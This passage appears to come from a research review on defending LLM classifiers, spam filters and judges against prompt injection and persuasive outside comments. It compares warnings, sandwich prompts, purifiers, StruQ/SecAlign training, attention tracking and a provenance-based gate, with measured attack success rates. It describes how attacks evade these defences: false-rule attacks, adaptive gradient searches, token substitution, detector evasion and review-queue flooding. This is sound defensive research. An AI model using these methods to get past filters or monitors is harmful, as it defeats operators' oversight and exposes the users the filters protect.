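A help desk can protect its classifier from outside comments by showing them to the model with a safeguard, such as a warning that nobody has verified them, or by keeping them out of the decision. With a safeguard, the label still depends partly on what the commenter writes, so a more skilfully written comment may still change the label. Keeping the comments out removes that dependence, but only if the help desk knows who wrote each piece of text.

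### Warnings, markers and repeated instructions

The simplest safeguards change only the prompt. The operator can warn the model about the untrusted text, enclose that text in markers (delimiting), or replace every space in it with a special character to distinguish it throughout from the rest of the prompt (datamarking). The operator can also repeat the task after the untrusted text (a "sandwich" prompt).

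Liu and colleagues tried such prompts against goal hijacks and against their Criteria Attack, which supplies a false rule for choosing the label. These are the success rates on Gemma-3-27B for toxic comments, film reviews and spam:

| Attack | No defence | Warning | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined (a goal hijack) | 100% / 100% / 100% | 26% / 2% / 68% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Criteria Attack | 94% / 94% / 96% | 94% / 94% / 96% | 94% / 94% / 96% |

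The warning against new commands nearly eliminated the Combined attack on film reviews but had no visible effect on the Criteria Attack. A model can follow that warning and still use a false definition of spam. On Qwen3-4B, no defensive prompt lowered the Criteria Attack's success rate by more than 9 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues wrote a warning that fits their own attack better. It tells Jev that the comments are unverified opinions and must not change its answer. When they added this warning to 75 inputs that had fooled Jev, Jev gave the right answer on 41. This doesn't show that the warning would work against comments written to overcome it, because the attacker had written these for a classifier without the warning.

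### Replaying an attack and rerunning it

In a replay test, researchers collect inputs that fooled the undefended classifier and send them again with the defence in place. In an adaptive test, they run the whole attack again on the defended classifier, so the attacker can learn from its answers. Wang and colleagues did both with LEVER, their search for persuasive comments that add no facts. The adaptive tests used about 60 items:

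| Defence | Replayed attacks blocked | Successes when rerun, without → with defence | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 41 of 75 (55%) | 20 → 14 | 30% |
| Delimiters | 43 of 75 (57%) | 20 → 14 | 30% |
| Datamarking | 37 of 75 (49%) | 21 → 16 | 24% |
| Sandwich | 31 of 75 (41%) | 21 → 13 | 38% |
| Review of low-confidence answers | 48 of 75 (64%) | 21 → 13 | 38% |
| Filter for rule changes | 49 of 75 (65%) | 21 → 8 | 62% |

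Delimiters blocked 57% of the old attacks, but when an attacker reran the search against them, the number of changed decisions fell only from 20 to 14. One likely reason is that LEVER stops as soon as Jev's answer is wrong by a small margin. A defence that shifts the probabilities slightly can undo many of those successes, but a search run against the defence continues until it passes the margin again.

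Replay tests can also rank defences badly. The sandwich prompt blocked the fewest replayed attacks, but it did at least as well as the other prompts when the attack search ran again against each defence. These adaptive results can't rank the prompts either, because they differ by only one to three successful attacks and each defence faced a single run. They do show that every defence helped somewhat, because each allowed significantly fewer successful attacks than three undefended runs ($p < 0.03$).

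The filter for rule changes was the strongest. It asks Jev separately whether any comment changes or reinterprets the operator's criterion, and discards the comments if so. It caught 46 of the 51 replayed comments that did this. When LEVER ran against the filter, six of its eight successes used other kinds of argument. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many helpful comments the filter would discard.

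Prompt defences also transfer poorly between models. The warning that blocked 41 of 75 replayed attacks on Jev blocked only 2 of 57 on strands, another decision model. Datamarking was the best of the four prompts on three models and the worst on a fourth, so operators have to test a prompt on the model they use.

### Rewriting or rejecting the input

Purification uses a second language model to rewrite each input before it reaches the classifier. Lin, Tanaka and Zhao (2024), in *Large Language Model Sentinel*, told this model to preserve the meaning, leave ordinary text unchanged, correct spelling errors and remove redundant symbols. They tested it on PromptAttack, which makes small edits to words, characters and sentences. Across six language tasks, the purifier cut the attack's average success rate against GPT-3.5 from 42% to 13% for one version and from 49% to 19% for a stronger one.

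The purifier sometimes missed obvious edits. One attack appends at most two stray characters to a sentence. GPT-3.5 classified 98% of unaltered film-review sentences correctly, but only 89% after this attack and purification, and 66% when the attacker also had examples to learn from. Lin and colleagues then had an attacking model alter the purified text again and the purifier respond, and neither clearly outperformed the other.

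These results are from 2024 and an old model, and using a purifier in a spam filter would raise two further problems. Irregular spelling is evidence of spam, so a purifier that corrects it makes spam harder to detect. A false rule written in good English contains nothing to correct, and a purifier that preserves meaning will preserve the rule.

The operator can instead ask a second model whether the input contains an attack, and reject the input if it does. When Li, Xu and colleagues tried this on judges that grade translations, attack success fell from about 60% to 27%. But the detector also rejected a third of the harmless translations, which would be unacceptable for most mail filters.

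### Training the model against known attacks

Training can make a model less likely to follow commands in untrusted text. StruQ separates the operator's instruction from the data with special tokens, which software removes from the data itself. It trains the model on examples with injected commands, where the correct response follows only the operator's instruction. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of responses to the same injected input, teaching it to prefer the response that follows the operator over the one that follows the attacker.

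Liu and colleagues ran their attacks on models with each kind of training:

| Attack | StruQ: toxic / reviews / spam | SecAlign: toxic / reviews / spam |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | 18% / 11% / 17% | 2% / 1% / 12% |
| Topic Attack | 12% / 7% / 40% | 15% / 3% / 85% |
| Criteria Attack | 47% / 56% / 59% | 15% / 23% / 55% |

The Criteria Attack did much better than the Combined attack against both defences, which fits the idea that this training teaches models to reject commands rather than false rules. SecAlign still held the Criteria Attack to 15% on toxic comments. Topic Attack leads up to its command through an invented conversation. On spam, it was a bigger threat to SecAlign than the Criteria Attack, so training against commands doesn't stop all of them.

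The Criteria Attack figures are also a weaker measure of missed spam than they seem, because they include legitimate mail that the attack got labelled SPAM. If the correct decisions were evenly split between the two classes, an overall rate of 55% would mean that at least about 11% of the spam got through. The real share may be much higher, but finding it would require separate rates for the two classes.

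StruQ and SecAlign both did worse in a later test with more varied commands. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, point out that the original evaluations relied mainly on one injected command, an order to print a fixed phrase. They injected whole tasks instead and used the model's gradients to search for a string that would make the model switch to the injected task. On two benchmarks, the search succeeded 80% and 88% of the time against StruQ, and 24% and 72% against SecAlign.

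Researchers then adapted the search to each defence. Software removes StruQ's and SecAlign's special tokens from the data, so the attacker instead used ordinary tokens whose internal representations were closest to those of the special tokens. The attack's success rate rose to 100% on both benchmarks for StruQ, and to 46% and 88% for SecAlign. These searches covered only 50 and 25 cases and required access to the model's weights, so a spammer facing a private model couldn't run them directly.

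The training also made the models less useful. On a benchmark of seven language tasks that includes spam detection, the average score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. If a spam filter makes more mistakes on ordinary mail, its added resistance to an attacker's commands may not make up for them.

Training worked better against a narrower weakness, judges accepting answers with no content. Most of Master-RM's improvement came from training on 160,000 graded answers, which alone cut the average acceptance rate for empty answers from 12.6% in the original Qwen model to 1.1%. Zhao and colleagues also added 20,000 opening sentences to the training data, which lowered the average to 0.1% and the worst case from 11.5% to 2.9%. Agreement with human graders hardly changed (κ = 0.90 with the additions and 0.91 without).

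Zhao and colleagues measured those rates with ten fixed strings, so the rates don't show how well Master-RM would resist someone searching for new ones. New strings can fool other judges. "Mental process", which resembles one of the ten, got past GPT-4o 16% of the time on primary-school arithmetic. Having the judge reason first and vote over five runs cut Qwen2.5-72B's error rate from 67% to 51% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13% to 40%, so it is not a dependable substitute for training.

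### Tracking the model's attention

An operator with access to the model's internals can look for signs that the input is drawing attention away from the instruction. *Attention Tracker* (2024) introduced a detector of this kind. A language model has many attention heads, each of which spreads its attention over the earlier tokens. For each head, the detector computes a focus score,

$$\text{FS} = \frac{A(I)}{A(I) + A(x)},$$

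where $A(I)$ is the attention that the last token of the prompt pays to the operator's instruction and $A(x)$ is the attention it pays to the untrusted input. The detector averages the score over heads that lost focus sharply in a set of synthetic attacks, and flags an input if the average falls below a cutoff.

Liu and colleagues found that the Criteria Attack lowered the focus score on all three tasks. The drop was smaller than under goal hijacking, but attacked inputs could still be distinguished from clean ones. This makes attention tracking one of the few promising ways to detect false rules, and Liu and colleagues describe it as still reliable.

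That conclusion is too strong, because the detector fails against an attacker who targets it. Jia and colleagues searched for text that would both evade the detector and make the model carry out an injected task. On one benchmark, the share of attacks the detector missed rose from 0% to between 66% and 96%, depending on how much of the text the search could alter. On the other, it rose from 69% to 100%. This search also needed access to the model's internals, and it used injected tasks rather than false rules. Nobody seems to have adapted the Criteria Attack to evade the detector in this way.

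The 69% is a problem even without an adaptive attacker. On that benchmark, the detector had an AUC of 1.00. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked input looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The detector's scores therefore separated the two kinds of input completely, but its cutoff was in the wrong place. Liu and colleagues also reported a separation between clean and attacked emails, but a detector that relies on it could fail in practice if its cutoff is misplaced.

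Detection is also less accurate on long inputs. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, measured an average AUC of 0.97 on short prompts but only 0.57 on 51 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents read long outputs from software tools. On AgentDojo, attention to the instruction rose under attack in 42% of one model's heads, and the original detector ignores such heads. A version that uses every head reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo cases, but only 0.62 after training on the synthetic attacks.

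With 2,048 input tokens, the tracker also raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes, although Kawasaki and Lee think a more efficient implementation could reduce this. Customers of a hosted model such as Jev can't use the method because they can't see the model's attention.

### Deciding again without the outside comments

Wang and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't try to recognise bad comments. Their Provenance Gate relies on the application's record of who wrote each entry. Suppose the help desk authorises its technicians to report facts about a ticket, but not members of the public. For the ticket about the printer that jammed twice and is printing again, the gate works as follows:

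1. The application asks the model whether the original ticket reports a fault that is stopping work. The model answers no.
2. Replies arrive, and the application labels each one as authorised or unauthorised.
3. The gate removes the unauthorised replies and asks the model again. The answer is the trusted decision.
4. The same query asks whether any remaining reply changes or reinterprets the operator's rule, rather than only updating the facts.
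5. If the trusted decision matches the original one, the gate keeps it. If it differs, the gate accepts the change only if the model gives at least a 50% probability that the rule has stayed the same. Otherwise a person decides.
6. The application also has the model's answer with every reply included. If that differs from the trusted decision, the gate reports that outside comments would have changed the outcome.

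The decision also goes to a person when the trusted answer falls exactly on the boundary between two labels. If there are no authorised replies, the trusted decision is the original one, and the gate needs no extra query.

A gate could save computation by asking again only when the replies change the answer, but an attacker could exploit that. For example, a technician might report that the printer has now failed completely, while an outsider argues that a broken printer needn't stop anyone working. The two replies might cancel out, leaving the answer at no. The gate would then not ask again and would miss the technician's report, so the Provenance Gate always works out the trusted decision.

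The guarantee follows from what the gate uses. Let $s_0$ be the original record, $A$ the authorised replies, $U$ the unauthorised ones and $q$ the question. The gate computes its output from the model's answers to $q$ on

$$s_0 \quad\text{and}\quad s_0 \oplus A,$$

where $\oplus$ means adding replies to the record, together with the rule check on $s_0 \oplus A$. Since $U$ appears in none of these, any two sets of outside comments lead to the same output. An attacker who knows exactly how the gate works gains nothing from that knowledge.

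On Jev, the gate stopped all 75 replayed attacks, holding 74 changes and sending one borderline case to a person. The results were the same on the five other decision models. These results were almost guaranteed, because the replayed tickets had no authorised replies and the gate therefore returned the original decision, which the model had already got right. Wang and colleagues didn't run LEVER against the gate because no comment can affect the gate's output. An operator could get the same decisions by never showing outside comments to the model, but the gate also adds an alert and a check on authorised replies.

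### What the guarantee requires and costs

The gate depends on the application labelling every source correctly. An attacker who can write into the original record without a label, as Xu and colleagues assume for their attack, defeats the gate completely. An attacker who takes over a technician's account also defeats it, unless the rule check catches the change.

The model also has to give the same answer to the same input each time. Li and colleagues queried Jev repeatedly and found that it nearly does. With a less stable model, such as the LLM judges they tested, the gate would raise false alerts, and an attacker might keep posting comments to trigger new queries until one happened to return a wrong answer. Storing the trusted decision until an authorised reply arrives would prevent that.

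The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy. If the model misjudges the record, the gate returns the mistake. In Wang and colleagues' 18 test cases with computable answers, the largest version of kev never followed an outside comment, yet its final accuracy with the gate was 75%, compared with 96.7% for jev.

Useful corrections from outsiders have no effect either. If a customer points out that the record names the wrong printer, the decision stays the same until an authorised reviewer reads the comment and updates the record.

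The rule check can also hold back legitimate updates. It held back none on Jev, but it wrongly flagged 45.5% of authorised changes on the smallest version of kev. The test included only 18 such changes, so that is at most eight cases, and the true rate could be quite different. Flagged updates would go to a person rather than disappear, so a weak model would create more work for people but wouldn't let the attacker in.

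### When the whole input is untrusted

A spam filter can't use this defence on the email itself, because the sender wrote all of it and removing the unauthorised text would leave nothing to classify. Any filter whose output doesn't depend on the sender's text has this limit, since it must give the same label to every email with the same outside evidence. Ordinary software can still use evidence that the sender didn't write, such as the receiving server's own check of the sending domain, but the filter has to read the message to judge it.

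An operator can at least leave less room for argument with more specific instructions. Wang and colleagues recommend explicit thresholds and definitions, and Li and colleagues suggest criteria that name known tricks, such as forged verdicts. A spam filter's instructions could state that a request for a password counts as phishing regardless of the greeting, and that claims in the email about earlier checks should be ignored. Neither team measured how much this helps. It should work best against comments that exploit a vague criterion, but a clear definition in the operator's prompt didn't stop the Criteria Attack on toxic comments.

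The operator can also send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. Li and colleagues tested this on moderation, using the added sentence that asks only why someone might make a harmful request. The sentence got 7 requests past Jev, but Jev's confidence was below 0.7 on all of them, so sending cases below that threshold to a reviewer would have caught all 7.

That result resembles a replay test, because the sentence was the same for every request, whatever Jev answered. When LEVER was rerun against a similar rule, it kept searching until Jev was confidently wrong, and still changed 13 decisions, down from 21. Confidence-based review is therefore better at catching careless attackers than persistent ones. It also suits Jev better than a reasoning classifier, whose scores tend to be near 0 or 1 even when it is wrong.

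The reviewers' workload can be large. Wang and colleagues tested a rule that sends an answer to review if its confidence is below 0.8, or if a yes/no probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With no attack present, the rule sent 56 of 216 correct decisions (26%) to review. Widening the range would catch more attacks but create more work for reviewers.

An attacker can deliberately lengthen the review queue. Li and colleagues added a sentence to harmless requests saying that the wording might sound alarming but was legitimate. The GLM judges then held back 19–31% of the requests, up from 9–12%. Someone who sent many such requests could keep reviewers busy while a harmful one waited among them. The added sentence had no clear effect on Jev or the GPT judges, although Jev already raises the most false alarms without it.
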